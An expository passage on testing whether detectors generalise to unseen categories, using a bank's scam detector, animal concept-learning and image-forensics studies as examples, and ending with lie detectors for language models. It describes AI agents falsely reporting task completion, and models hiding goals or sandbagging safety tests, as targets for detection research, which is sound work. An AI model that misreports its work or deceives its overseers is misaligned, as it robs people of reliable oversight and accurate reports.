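### When future categories are not a random draw

All the intervals for new categories assume that future categories come at random from the same population as the tested ones. Testers rarely draw categories this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR's method treats its tasks as a sample from some relevant distribution, although METR designed the tasks itself.

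*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a theory paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, works out what a limited number of tests can establish with and without random draws. When the tests and the future cases are drawn at random from the same distribution, the average test result is a good estimate of the average result on future cases, for any model. This also applies when whole categories are drawn at random, with each category counting as one test.

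The other kind of claim covers every distribution in a class, for example by giving the error rate on each of m kinds of scam. If the kinds have nothing in common, results on one give no information about the others. The number of tests needed to estimate every error rate to within ε then grows in proportion to m/ε². Estimating only the worst of the m error rates takes no fewer tests.

Overlap between the kinds reduces the number. The tester draws examples from one common pool q and weights each result by p(z)/q(z), which is how much more common example z is in category p than in the pool. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed is then at most proportional to

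(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²

where V measures how far the categories are from the best common pool. To find V, take the average of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² over the pool for each category, note the largest of these averages, and choose the pool that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose parcel scams use templates A and B equally often, prize scams use B and C, and security alerts use A and C. In a pool with equal shares of the three templates, a parcel scam's weights are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. The average squared difference between these weights and 1 is (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3, so V = 0.5. If the three kinds shared no templates, V would be 2. By this formula, sharing templates halves the number of tests, because the multiplier falls from 3 to 1.5.

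Wu and colleagues state that this method requires the tester to know the whole class of distributions in advance. The bank can't calculate weights for a scam that nobody has invented yet. If the new scam uses a template D missing from the pool, the weight for D has a zero in the denominator, and no number of tests on the pool gives a guarantee for those messages.

Claims about every case are even harder to support. Suppose a model has 1,048,576 possible inputs and fails on a block of 261 consecutive ones. A tester who tries 1,000 inputs without knowing where the block is has at most a 25% chance of hitting it. Otherwise, the results are the same as for a model that never fails. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that it applies even to fairly simple models, because a small program is enough to produce such a block. The bank can therefore use tests to support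 a claim about average accuracy, but not the claim that no scam will get past its detector.

The bank's categories are not a random draw either. Its engineers know about the scams that customers reported, and criminals prefer new kinds that get past detectors. Suppose the detector's accuracy on all possible new kinds follows the same normal distribution as its accuracy on the eight tested ones, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 15 points. If criminals try five kinds and keep the one that the detector handles worst, its accuracy on that kind will average about 63%, which is below the interval of 67% to 93%.

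Changes over time can break the assumption even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. David's GPT-3.5 detector, for example, did much worse on the two newest OpenAI models than on the one before them. If the decline continues, its average over the three would be a poor forecast for the next model. Testing more categories from the wrong population only narrows the interval around the wrong average.

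Without the assumption, the engineers can still report the accuracy on each named category and which of two detectors did better on those categories. For a category with 500 messages and 80% accuracy, the interval is about ±3.5 points. They can also reject a claim that the detector works on any new kind of scam, because one clear failure disproves it.

A weaker assumption supports a weaker forecast. If the engineers assume only that at least three quarters of future categories will resemble a random draw from the tested population, the detector could be wrong every time on the rest. In that worst case, the lower limit on its average accuracy falls from 67% to 0.75 × 67%, or about 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing on an even mix of scams and honest messages.

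The engineers can partly check the assumption by ordering the held-out categories by when they first appeared and looking for a decline in accuracy. With eight categories, they would notice only a steep decline. Their report could then read: "Average accuracy was 80% on the eight kinds of scam listed here, all reported by our customers. If next year's kinds resemble a random draw from the same population, we expect an average between 67% and 93%. We have not tested the detector against criminals who adapt to it."

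## Finding out why a score fell or held up

Suppose the bank's detector is right on 95% of messages from familiar categories and 75% of messages from a new one, appeals for charity. The detector may not have learned what makes a message a scam. Charity appeals may also be hard for any detector, because genuine charities ask strangers for money too. The new labels may follow a different rule, the share of scams may differ, or the threshold may be in the wrong place. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the engineers have to find the cause before they try to fix it. They should check high scores just as carefully, because a detector can do well on a new category for reasons unrelated to what makes a message a scam.

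### The ceiling control

To measure how hard a category is, the tester trains a second model with the category included and tests both models on the same examples. The second model's score is the ceiling, C(U). It splits the category gap in two:

A(S) − A(U) = [A(S) − C(U)] + [C(U) − A(U)]

The first bracket is difficulty and the second is missing transfer. Suppose a second detector, whose training included other charity appeals, is right on 83% of the test appeals. The 20-point gap then consists of 95 − 83 = 12 points of difficulty and 83 − 75 = 8 points of missing transfer. We could expect a better way of generalising from the old categories to recover about 8 of the 20 points.

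*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models in new settings, uses this control where it has enough data. In one dataset, a model looks at microscope images of cells and names the genetic treatment the cells received. After training on 33 laboratory experiments, it scored 35.9% on new images from those experiments and 29.9% on images from 14 others, a gap of 6.0 points. The researchers then replaced some of the training images with images from the 14 experiments, and accuracy on the other images from those 14 rose to 39.8%. Missing transfer accounted for 9.9 points of the gap and difficulty for −3.9. The new experiments were slightly easier, mainly because they contained less of a cell type that the model handled badly, so the gap was smaller than the loss from missing transfer.

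Replacing images instead of adding them kept the training set the same size, so extra data cannot explain the higher score. The control still requires enough labelled examples of the new category for both training and testing. With too few training examples, the ceiling will be too low, and some of the model's failure to transfer will be mistaken for the category's difficulty.

The ceiling can also be too high. In the earlier example with two cues, a detector that relied on requests for money was right 90% of the time in every category, so it transferred perfectly. If job offers had a stock phrase of their own, a detector trained on them could score 100%. The formula would count the 10-point difference as missing transfer, because its second bracket measures everything a model gains from labelled examples of the category, including shortcuts.

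When a second training run is impractical, the tester can check whether other models also score lower on the new examples. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) selected the best of several candidate programs on 60 examples, then scored all the candidates on new examples. Every candidate's score fell by 7 to 8 points, and the new coding problems included some from a harder tier of contest. The winner's score therefore probably fell because the new problems were harder, not because the program suited only the 60 examples.

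### New model families in ModelLens

ModelLens recommends AI models for a new dataset without running them. It learns from 1.62 million published test results. Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *MODELLENS*, tested whether it could rank models from families it had no results for. They removed 13 recent families, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, from the training data and compared the resulting system with one trained on all the data, using 19,850 ranking tasks.

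| Measure | Trained without the 13 families | Trained on all families |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the top ten (NDCG@10) | 0.723 | 0.761 |
| Best model is in the top ten (Hit@10) | 0.775 | 0.767 |
| Quality of the top 30 (NDCG@30) | 0.748 | 0.849 |
| Rank correlation (weighted Kendall) | −0.075 | 0.157 |

NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for placing good models near the top. On the first two measures, leaving the families out of training lowered the scores little or not at all. The rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, so the system trained without the families ordered the whole list no better than chance.

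The results for single families show why the ceiling is useful:

| Family | NDCG@10, trained without the 13 families | NDCG@10, trained on all | Missing transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 0.526 | 0.604 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek | 0.607 | 0.775 | 0.168 |
| Yi | 0.737 | 0.735 | −0.001 |
| Phi | 0.799 | 0.870 | 0.071 |

Aya has the lowest score in the first column, but DeepSeek has more than twice as much missing transfer. Aya and Phi lost about the same amount, although their scores are far apart. (Each row covers every task with at least one model from that family, so the rows overlap, and Aya's has only 43 tasks.)

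The ceiling is uncertain because Cai, Mo and colleagues describe the second system as trained on "the full data", which may include the results it was tested on. If the system memorised some of those results, the ceiling would be too high and the failure to transfer would look larger than it is.

### Class balance, threshold and labels

A detector's accuracy can differ between two datasets because the share of positive cases differs, even if it works equally well on both. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when the disease is rare and tested when it is common. Suppose a scam detector catches 70% of scams and flags 2% of honest messages in every category. If 10% of the messages are scams, its accuracy is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 98 = 95.2%. If half are scams, its accuracy is 84%. To check for this cause, the tester can recalculate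 both accuracies with the same share of scams, or compare recall and false-positive rates directly.

A threshold that is too high for the new category, as it was for the bank's security alerts, lowers recall and the false-positive rate but leaves AUROC unchanged.

Labels are harder to check. The bank's archive might label every appeal from an unregistered charity a scam, including honest appeals from small local groups. The control is to have people relabel a sample using the training definition, without seeing the original labels, and then score the detector again. (Lie detectors often face this problem, because it can be unclear whether a false statement is a lie.)

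Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to separate changed labels from unfamiliar inputs. They train an extra classifier to distinguish training examples from new ones. Examples that it can't confidently place are common to both sets, and the method gives them the most weight:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are how common an input x is in the training data and the new data. The drop in performance then has three parts:

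1. The model makes more errors on the shared examples than on the training data as a whole, using training labels in both cases. The new data contain more of the familiar examples that were already hard, and giving these more weight in training may help.
2. On the shared examples, the model makes more errors with the new labels than with the old ones. The link between input and label has changed, so the tester needs new labels or additional features.
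3. The model makes more errors on the new data as a whole than on the shared examples. The remedy is to collect more examples of the unfamiliar kind.

The method suits gradual changes, such as moving an employment model from West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, to Maryland, where it was 61%. Because an entirely new category has few examples like those in the training data, most of the drop may fall into the third part. That part combines the category's difficulty with the model's failure to transfer what it learned, so the tester still needs a ceiling to separate them.

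All these controls need labels from the new category. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that nobody can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data have changed.

### The few-shot control

In the few-shot control, the tester adds a few labelled examples from the new category to the training data and measures how quickly the score recovers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, did this with a probe that detects when an AI agent falsely reports completing a task. For example, an agent that can't open a PDF might write a summary of it anyway without mentioning the failure.

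Xu and colleagues left one family of tasks out of training and set aside about 40% of its tasks as a fixed query set for testing. They then added examples from the family's other tasks. All runs of a task stayed together, so none of the added examples came from a test task, and the scores before and after the addition are comparable. The table gives the results for agents running on the language model Qwen3-8B.

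| Examples added per group | Web research, AUROC | Web research, F1 | PDF reading, AUROC | PDF reading, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.902 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.905 | 0.690 |
| 8 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.915 | 0.725 |

Each group pairs one of three prompts with one of three outcomes: a false report, an honest report of failure, or a success. There are nine groups, so four examples per group makes 36 in total, and eight makes 72.

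The probe failed on the two families in different ways. On web research, it ranked the runs no better than chance, so no threshold would have worked. On PDF reading, its AUROC was almost as high as in the main test (0.909), where its training included every family, but its F1 was 0.677, compared with 0.801. The probe still ranked the PDF-reading runs well, so the lower F1 probably came from the threshold or from a different share of false reports.

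The fast recovery on web research shows that the model's activations contain information that separates false reports from the rest, and that a simple probe can find it with 36 examples, so the task is not impossibly hard and the labels are not random. The original probe may still have been far from learning the concept, because the retrained probe could have learned it entirely from the new examples. The tester can check this by training another probe on the 36 examples alone. If that probe also reaches about 0.84, the other task families contributed almost nothing, but if it reaches only 0.60, the original probe had learned something useful from them that needed a small correction.

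The added examples can also teach the model a shortcut that works only in the new category. If the score recovers slowly, the category might need more examples or have inconsistent labels.

### Cues shared by every category

Holding out a category exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on that category. Suppose a language model wrote all the scam messages in the bank's data, while the honest messages came from real customers. A detector could learn to recognise the language model's style and score 98% on every held-out category. The engineers can expose this by testing the detector on scams written by people and honest messages written by the same language model. The table shows the share of messages that such a detector might flag.

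| | Written by people | Written by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 15% | 98% |
| Honest messages | 2% | 93% |

The original test covered only model-written scams and human-written honest messages. Adding human-written scams and model-written honest messages shows that the detector mostly responds to whether a model or a human wrote the message.

The MCAIR data contain a possible cue of this sort. GPT-5.5 wrote all the tasks that agents could complete, and every run that Xu and colleagues kept from these tasks is labelled "faithful". The impossible tasks came from an earlier benchmark. Tasks by GPT-5.5 account for 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful runs but none of the 940 unfaithful ones, so a probe could classify many runs correctly by recognising the kind of task.

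Some of the results fit this explanation. One of the probe's inputs is the activations at the start of the agent's first step, before the agent has done anything. Removing this input lowered F1 from 0.801 to 0.695 for Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the first step matters because it contains the task requirements, which is also plausible. The chance-level result on web research is evidence against a cue that works in every family. Scoring the probe only on the impossible tasks, which produced 940 false reports and 839 honest ones, would test the explanation directly.

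### Linguistic differences and detector failures

Xia and colleagues tried to remove such cues before testing detectors of machine-written text. They deleted openings such as "Certainly!", headings, bullet points and leftover placeholders, and asked the language models to match the length of the human texts. They used 12,000 human texts from four domains (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions). For each text, each of seven language models wrote one counterpart with each of six prompting strategies, for a total of 504,000 machine-written texts.

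Xia and colleagues trained each detector on one combination of domain, language model and prompt, then tested it with one of the three changed at a time. Accuracy was nearly perfect when nothing changed. It dropped to between 80% and 89% when the change involved a prompt containing three human-written examples. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. The largest drop came from changing the domain. Detectors trained on abstracts were right on as few as 57% of news texts, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on news were almost always right about news, so nearly all of this drop reflects a failure to transfer from abstracts to news rather than the difficulty of news itself.

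To look for explanations, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, such as the share of past-tense verbs. For each feature, they calculated

shift = (human − machine, in training) − (human − machine, in testing)

If past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in human texts and 4% in machine texts during training, but 6% in both during testing, the gap between human and machine texts falls from 2 points to 0, a shift of 2 points. The researchers then correlated these shifts with accuracy.

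| Change | Strongest correlation, DeBERTa detectors | Strongest correlation, RoBERTa detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.11 (passive voice) | 0.12 (present tense) |
| Language model | 0.42 (past tense) | 0.39 ("it") |
| Domain | 0.30 (passive voice) | 0.29 (passive voice) |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.42, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. Some correlations within a single domain and language model were above 0.7, but each is the highest of 80 and comes from only 36 accuracies. If no feature mattered and all were independent, the highest would still be about 0.4 by chance.

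Under the stricter of two corrections for testing so many features, between 15 and 28 features remained significant for changes of language model, depending on the detector. None remained significant for changes of domain, where accuracy fell most. Passive voice is therefore a weak explanation for the 57%.

The formula may also miss features that do equal harm in both directions of transfer. The shift from abstracts to news is the opposite of the shift from news to abstracts, so equal drops in accuracy cancel out in the correlation.

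Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causes. Researchers could establish whether passive voice affects the detector's accuracy by rewriting passive sentences in the test texts as active ones, leaving everything else alone, and measuring the accuracy again.

### Untrained baselines and shuffled labels

A pretrained model scored before further training is one kind of untrained baseline, and a program's default strategy can be another. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026) trained neural networks to guide Vampire, a program that proves theorems, and tested them on other collections of problems. One network seemed to transfer because it beat Vampire's default strategy on problems from the Mizar collection, but its training data included some Mizar problems. When the researchers removed these and trained a new network, the new network's performance soon fell below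 the default. When a test category is merely close to some training categories, researchers can run the same check by removing the closest ones, retraining, and seeing whether the score holds up.

ModelLens needs a similar baseline. In a separate test on new models, ranking the candidates by size alone gave an NDCG@10 of 0.807 but a rank correlation of only 0.055. The tasks were different, so the 0.807 is not a baseline for the 0.723 on unseen families, but it shows that a nearly uninformative ranking can have a high NDCG. Hit@10 can mislead in the same way, because if a task has only 12 candidates, a random top ten includes the best one 83% of the time.

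To check the procedure itself, the tester can shuffle the training labels, train a detector, score it on the held-out category, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. The average AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information from the held-out data is leaking into the procedure, for example because the tester picks the best of 20 settings by their held-out scores.

The spread of the random-label scores matters too. A detector trained on random labels may by chance rank longer messages higher, which could give it an AUROC of 0.7 if the scams in the held-out category are longer than the honest messages. If 95 of the 100 random-label scores are between 0.3 and 0.7, a score of 0.68 from training on the real labels is weak evidence of learning.

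The tester can also shuffle labels only within each category, which preserves each category's share of scams. A detector trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which categories contain more scams. If it scores as well as the detector trained on the true labels, that detector has probably learned little else.

### From the pattern to the cause

Several causes can apply at once, so the tester should start with the checks that need no new training, such as recalculating accuracy with equal class balance.

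| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls; recall and false-positive rate stay the same | Different class balance | Compare scores at the same balance |
| AUROC holds; recall and false-positive rate both fall or both rise | Threshold in the wrong place | Find the best threshold for the category, as a diagnosis only |
| Score recovers after people relabel the examples | Labels follow a different rule | Agree on one definition and relabel the rest |
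| Held-out score and ceiling are both low | Category hard for any model, or inconsistent labels | Check whether people agree on the labels |
| Held-out score is low; ceiling is high | Missing transfer | Run the few-shot control |
| A few examples restore the score; those examples alone do as well | Old categories taught little of use here | Collect more examples of the new category |
| A few examples restore the score; those examples alone do much worse | Partial transfer | Keep the old training data and add the new examples |
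| High score falls when the nearest categories leave training | Category was close to a training category | Report the distance and test a more distant category |
| High scores everywhere; failure when the author or generator changes | Cue shared by every category | Balance authors across labels and retrain |
| An untrained model or simple rule scores as high | Easy test, or knowledge from pretraining | Report the gain over the baseline |
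| Shuffled labels average well above chance | Leak in the procedure | Fix the leak before interpreting any score |

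## Testing whether more training categories help

A detector may fail on a held-out category because its learning method can't pick up the concept or because it trained on too few categories. If the bank's detector trains on three kinds of scam and fails on a fourth, its engineers can't tell whether to change the method or collect more kinds of scam. They can find out by varying the number of training categories and plotting held-out accuracy against that number.

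### How to draw the curve

Suppose the bank now has 20 kinds of scam, each with matching honest messages. The engineers hold out the same four kinds throughout, then:

1. Draw k of the other 16 kinds at random, for k = 2, 4, 8 and 16.
2. Train a new detector on 3,200 messages, with 3,200/k from each kind.
3. Measure its accuracy on new messages of the k training kinds and on the four held-out kinds.
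4. Repeat with several random draws for each k below 16, and average.

The total stays at 3,200 messages because otherwise a detector trained on 16 kinds would also be trained on eight times as many messages as one trained on two. The table shows three curves the engineers might get (the numbers are invented).

| Training categories | Messages from each | Method A, held out | Method B, held out | Method C, held out |
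|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 800 | 50% | 71% | 90% |
| 8 | 400 | 52% | 83% | 89% |
| 16 | 200 | 51% | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on seen categories, k = 16 | | 98% | 93% | 91% |

Method A memorises something about each kind of scam, such as its stock phrase, so its held-out accuracy stays near chance no matter how many kinds it trains on. Method B learns the concept of a scam, and as it trains on more kinds, its held-out accuracy rises almost to its accuracy on the kinds it has seen. Method C needs only two kinds to do well on held-out ones, perhaps because a pretrained model already represents the concept. With two training kinds, A and B both have low held-out accuracy, so a single hold-out test at that point would give the engineers little reason to prefer B.

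More categories can help even when the total number of training messages is fixed, because a stock phrase used in only one kind of scam becomes less useful, while a request for money is useful in every kind. The phrase identifies half of the training scams when there are 2 categories but only a sixteenth when there are 16. However, adding categories leaves fewer examples in each, which can lower the curve. A second curve, with a fixed number of messages per category, shows whether this is happening.

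### Pigeons, monkeys and pairs of pictures

The most thorough tests of this sort come from animal psychology. Between 2002 and 2006, Jeffrey Katz, Anthony Wright and colleagues tested whether monkeys and pigeons could learn the concept "same". Goodman (2011) describes the pigeon experiment in detail in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*. After a pigeon pecked a picture on a screen 20 times, a second picture appeared below it, next to a white rectangle. The bird had to peck the lower picture if the two pictures were the same, and the rectangle if they were different.

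Training began with eight pictures, which make 8 "same" pairs and 56 "different" pairs. A bird could get all of these right by memorising the 8 "same" pairs and pecking the rectangle for every other pair, without comparing the pictures. On new pictures it would always peck the rectangle and be right half the time.

Once a bird had learned the training pairs, it took a transfer test of six sessions, each with 90 familiar trials and 10 trials with new pictures. The researchers then repeatedly doubled the training set, from 8 pictures up to 1,024, and ran a transfer test at every size except 16. Each picture corresponds to a training category. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, from 64 pairs for 8 pictures to 65,536 for 256, so memorising becomes much harder.

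*Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) compares the results with those of later experiments on two birds of the crow family.

| Species | Accuracy on new pictures after training on 8 | Training pictures needed for full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 50% (chance) | 256 |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% (chance) | 128 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
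| Black-billed magpies | Better than pigeons and monkeys | 128 |

Full transfer means that an animal is as accurate on new pictures as on its training pictures, so the category gap is zero. The pigeons and monkeys were 80% to 85% accurate on their training pictures. Goodman recounts that the pigeons showed no transfer after training on 8 or 32 pictures and partial transfer after 64 or 128. Partial transfer is ambiguous, because a bird might compare the pictures on some trials and rely on memory on others. The accuracy comparison is also approximate, because each bird saw new pictures on only 60 trials per test, which gives a measured accuracy of 80% a standard error of about 5 points.

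*Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that the birds' accuracy on new pictures rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Each doubling of the training set therefore added about the same number of points.

The researchers did not hold the total amount of training constant, so a pigeon that had reached 256 pictures had also practiced far more than one still on its first eight. To control for this, two other groups kept training on the original eight pictures. One took the transfer tests at the same points in training as the main group, and the other took a single test at the end. Neither group transferred to new pictures, so practice alone does not explain the rise in transfer.

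The number of examples an animal needs also depends on how it learns. Wright and Kelly describe an experiment in which newly hatched ducklings followed one moving pair of objects, either identical or different, for 25 minutes. Afterwards, the ducklings preferred to follow new pairs with the same relation.

### Objections to calling it a concept

With more training pictures, a test picture is also more likely to resemble one of them. Zentall, Peng and Mueller (2023), in *Pigeons learn two matching tasks, two nonmatching tasks, or one of each*, give the example of a flower in a training picture that helps a bird with a flower in a test picture. Wright and Katz reported that the animals' accuracy on new pictures had little or no correlation with people's ratings of how similar those pictures were to the training set. If birds and people judge similarity in roughly the same way, this is good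 evidence that the animals weren't relying on such resemblances.

A deeper objection is that an animal can transfer perfectly without any idea of sameness. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that it need only estimate how much the items in front of it vary, and respond one way when the variation is low and another way when it is high. Entropy is one measure of variation. For n equally common kinds of item, it is log₂ n bits, so 16 different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons have 0.

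Experiments with large groups of icons support this account. In one discussed by Penn and colleagues, baboons learned to match groups of 16 icons by whether the icons were all alike or all different. When the sample had only two icons, the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials. We would expect this if they had trouble telling 1 bit of entropy from 0. A later review, *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization* (2021), concludes that pigeons, baboons and human adults all use entropy with such groups.

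Katz and Wright used only two pictures at a time, which makes entropy a weaker cue. *Same/Different Concept Learning* (2006) reports that pigeons also transferred fully in a version of the task with delays of up to 30 seconds, so they did not depend on a visual pattern formed by two adjacent pictures. They might still have learned "very similar" instead of "identical", because both rules give the right answer for pairs of unrelated photographs. The rules disagree only on nearly identical pairs. *The comparative psychology of same-different judgments by humans (Homo sapiens) and monkeys* compared people and monkeys on pairs with small and large differences. The results supported the hypothesis that people count any visible difference as "different", while monkeys respond to the degree of similarity.

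Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning same and different relations*, prefer a harder test, in which an animal sees a pair such as AA and must choose XX over YZ. Macaques that had passed a same/different task were still at chance on this one after more than 10,000 trials. (Gentner and colleagues also state that pigeons cannot pass the same/different task with two items, which conflicts with Katz and Wright's results.)

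Even if the objections are right and the rule is not sameness, a pigeon trained on 256 pictures has learned a rule that works on new photographs.

### Neural networks on the same task

Neural networks can also learn to label two shapes "same" or "different" without learning a rule that works on other shapes. Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on pairs of irregular outlines. According to the summary in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory on generalizing visual relations* (2023), the networks were usually right on shapes that resembled the training shapes and wrong on dissimilar shapes such as lines and arrows.

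Other networks do much better. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) that certain pretrained transformers were almost perfectly accurate on unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning on abstract shapes without colour or texture gave the best transfer, so the choice of training images mattered too. The network in *Mind the GAP* (2024) was about equally accurate on 11 of 13 new types of shape and slightly less accurate on straight lines and rectangles.

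These experiments varied the network, its pretraining or the kind of training image. Each result is therefore like one point on the pigeons' curve. A failure such as the one Puebla and Bowers reported does not show that the same network would fail after training on 50 types of shape.

### Thousands of image generators

*Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) measured how the performance of detectors of AI-generated images changes with the number of generators used in training. Park and Owens collected images from 4,803 generators, most of them variants of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had shared online. They then trained detectors on images from between 3 and 3,333 generators, using 100,000 training images each time and ten random draws of generators for each number tested.

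Performance on unseen generators rose steadily with the number of training generators and began to level off beyond about 1,000. All the training generators used latent diffusion, which builds an image in compressed form and then expands it. The gains were nonetheless largest on other types of generator, such as GANs, an older design that trains two networks against each other.

The results for few generators are less certain than those for many. The main collection has about 403 images per generator, so three generators would supply about 1,200. To reach 100,000 images, Park and Owens must have generated more or repeated some, and the paper does not specify which. If they repeated images, the number of different images also grew with the number of generators, up to about 250 generators.

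In a second experiment, they compared training on 1,000 random generators with training on the 10 most popular ones, using various numbers of images. The 1,000 gave better results every time. For both groups, performance began to level off at about 27,000 images. The advantage of the 1,000 generators was larger in accuracy than in average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve), which does not depend on a threshold. Training on more generators may therefore help set the right threshold for new ones.

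The variety of training generators mattered as well as their number. A detector trained on 19 generators of several types used fewer than half as many images as one trained on 4,763 latent-diffusion generators, but did about as well on commercial generators. Training on both sets gave better results than training on either alone.

Comparing published datasets would not have revealed the effect of the number of training categories. The table shows results on 21 generators that were not in Park and Owens's training data.

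| Training data | Generators | Generated images | Mean average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 8 | 1.4 million | 0.912 | 81.8% |
| RED140 | 140 | 140,000 | 0.764 | 56.2% |
| Community Forensics | 4,782 | 2.7 million | 0.987 | 89.2% |

The detector trained on RED140 performed much worse than the one trained on GenImage, even though RED140 has many more generators. But RED140 also has a tenth as many images and a different mix of generators, and the two detectors used different types of network. Park and Owens could attribute an improvement to the number of generators only because they varied that number within one collection.

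### Two other reasons for a rising curve

The first is that added categories may be closer to the test category. If the distances from the training categories to the test category are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the nearest of k training categories is at an average distance of 1/(k + 1), which is 0.33 for two categories and 0.06 for 16. A method that copies the answer from the most similar training message would therefore improve as categories were added, without learning what a scam is.

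To control for this, the engineers can choose one training category for each held-out category, include it in every training set, and exclude any category closer to the held-out one. The distance from the held-out category to the nearest training category then stays the same as k grows. They should also plot the curve for a simple program that gives each test message the label of the most similar training message. If that curve rises as steeply as the detector's, similarity is enough to explain the rise.

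The second is that new categories often come from new sources. If each kind of scam comes from a different archive, the detector may improve because it has seen more archives. The control is to vary the two numbers separately, keeping the total number of messages fixed and testing on new kinds of scam from an archive that is not in the training data. The results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

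| | Messages from one archive | Messages from four archives |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of scam | 70% | 80% |
| Sixteen kinds of scam | 72% | 83% |

An engineer who switched from training on four kinds of scam from one archive to sixteen kinds from four archives would see a rise of 13 points, but only 2 or 3 of those points would come from the extra kinds of scam.

Park and Owens's curve has this problem, because images from a new generator may differ in subject matter and in how they were resized and compressed, as well as in the generator's design. They suggest that any of these differences could explain the gains. Subject matter seems the least likely explanation, since changing the set of real images whose captions were used as prompts made only a marginal difference. To test the effect of image processing, a researcher could resize and compress all the images the same way before training,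 then draw the curve again.

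## Lie detectors tested on new kinds of lie

Nobody has a collection of reliably labelled examples of the lies that most worry developers of language models, whereas a bank can eventually collect examples of a new scam from customers who report their losses. A capable model might, for example, hide a goal from its developers, or deliberately do badly on a safety test so that they release it. Detectors have to learn from other lies, so the important ones are always an unseen category. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call these important cases strategic deception, in which the model systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They consider the lack of good test cases the main obstacle to progress in the field.

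### Lies and lie detectors

Most studies count a model as lying when it makes a false statement while believing the opposite, which is a simpler test than strategic deception. Researchers usually establish the belief by asking the same question without any pressure to lie. If a model normally gives Paris as the capital of France but answers "Lyon" after an instruction to deceive, the second answer is a lie, whereas answering "Lyon" both times is a mistake.

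Researchers mainly use four kinds of detector:

- A judge is a second language model that reads the conversation, and sometimes the reasoning the first model wrote before replying, and rates how likely the reply is to be a lie.
- An activation probe scores the model's activations during the reply. Its training data usually pair the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to deceive.
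- A follow-up probe scores the activations after a question such as "Did you lie?"
- An unrelated-questions classifier looks for a pattern in the model's answers to fixed yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie.

### Early reports of transfer

In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues introduced the unrelated-questions classifier. They wrote 48 questions, including "Is it ever wrong to lie?", "Is Venezuela located in Asia?" and some in a made-up language. After each suspected lie, they asked these questions one at a time, resetting the conversation before each new one. A logistic regression turned the answers into a probability that the model had lied. They trained it only on answers from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie or tell the truth about factual questions.

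| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | above 0.99 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Role-play in which a lie helps, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog | 0.76 |
| Wrong answers after examples in which "A" was always correct | 0.69 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

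Replacing the yes-or-no answers with the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" raised the last two scores to 0.77 and 0.74. The detector transferred almost perfectly to new topics but much less well to new reasons for lying. Lies about mathematics and geography are the same kind of lie if both follow the instruction "lie when answering".

The classifier may also have relied on a shortcut, which was to detect whether the model was likely to lie in its next answers. Its score correlated strongly with that likelihood (0.84 to 0.96). Models that had just lied on instruction often went on lying, so this cue worked in training, but it would fail on a model that protects one secret and is otherwise honest. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.98 on models instructed to lie about a single topic, which is evidence that the classifier did not rely only on the shortcut.

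### Which lies defeat detectors

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open-weight models. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. A judge did best overall. Probes trained in the usual way were near chance on most of the datasets with a threshold that let them flag 1% of ordinary replies.

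Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

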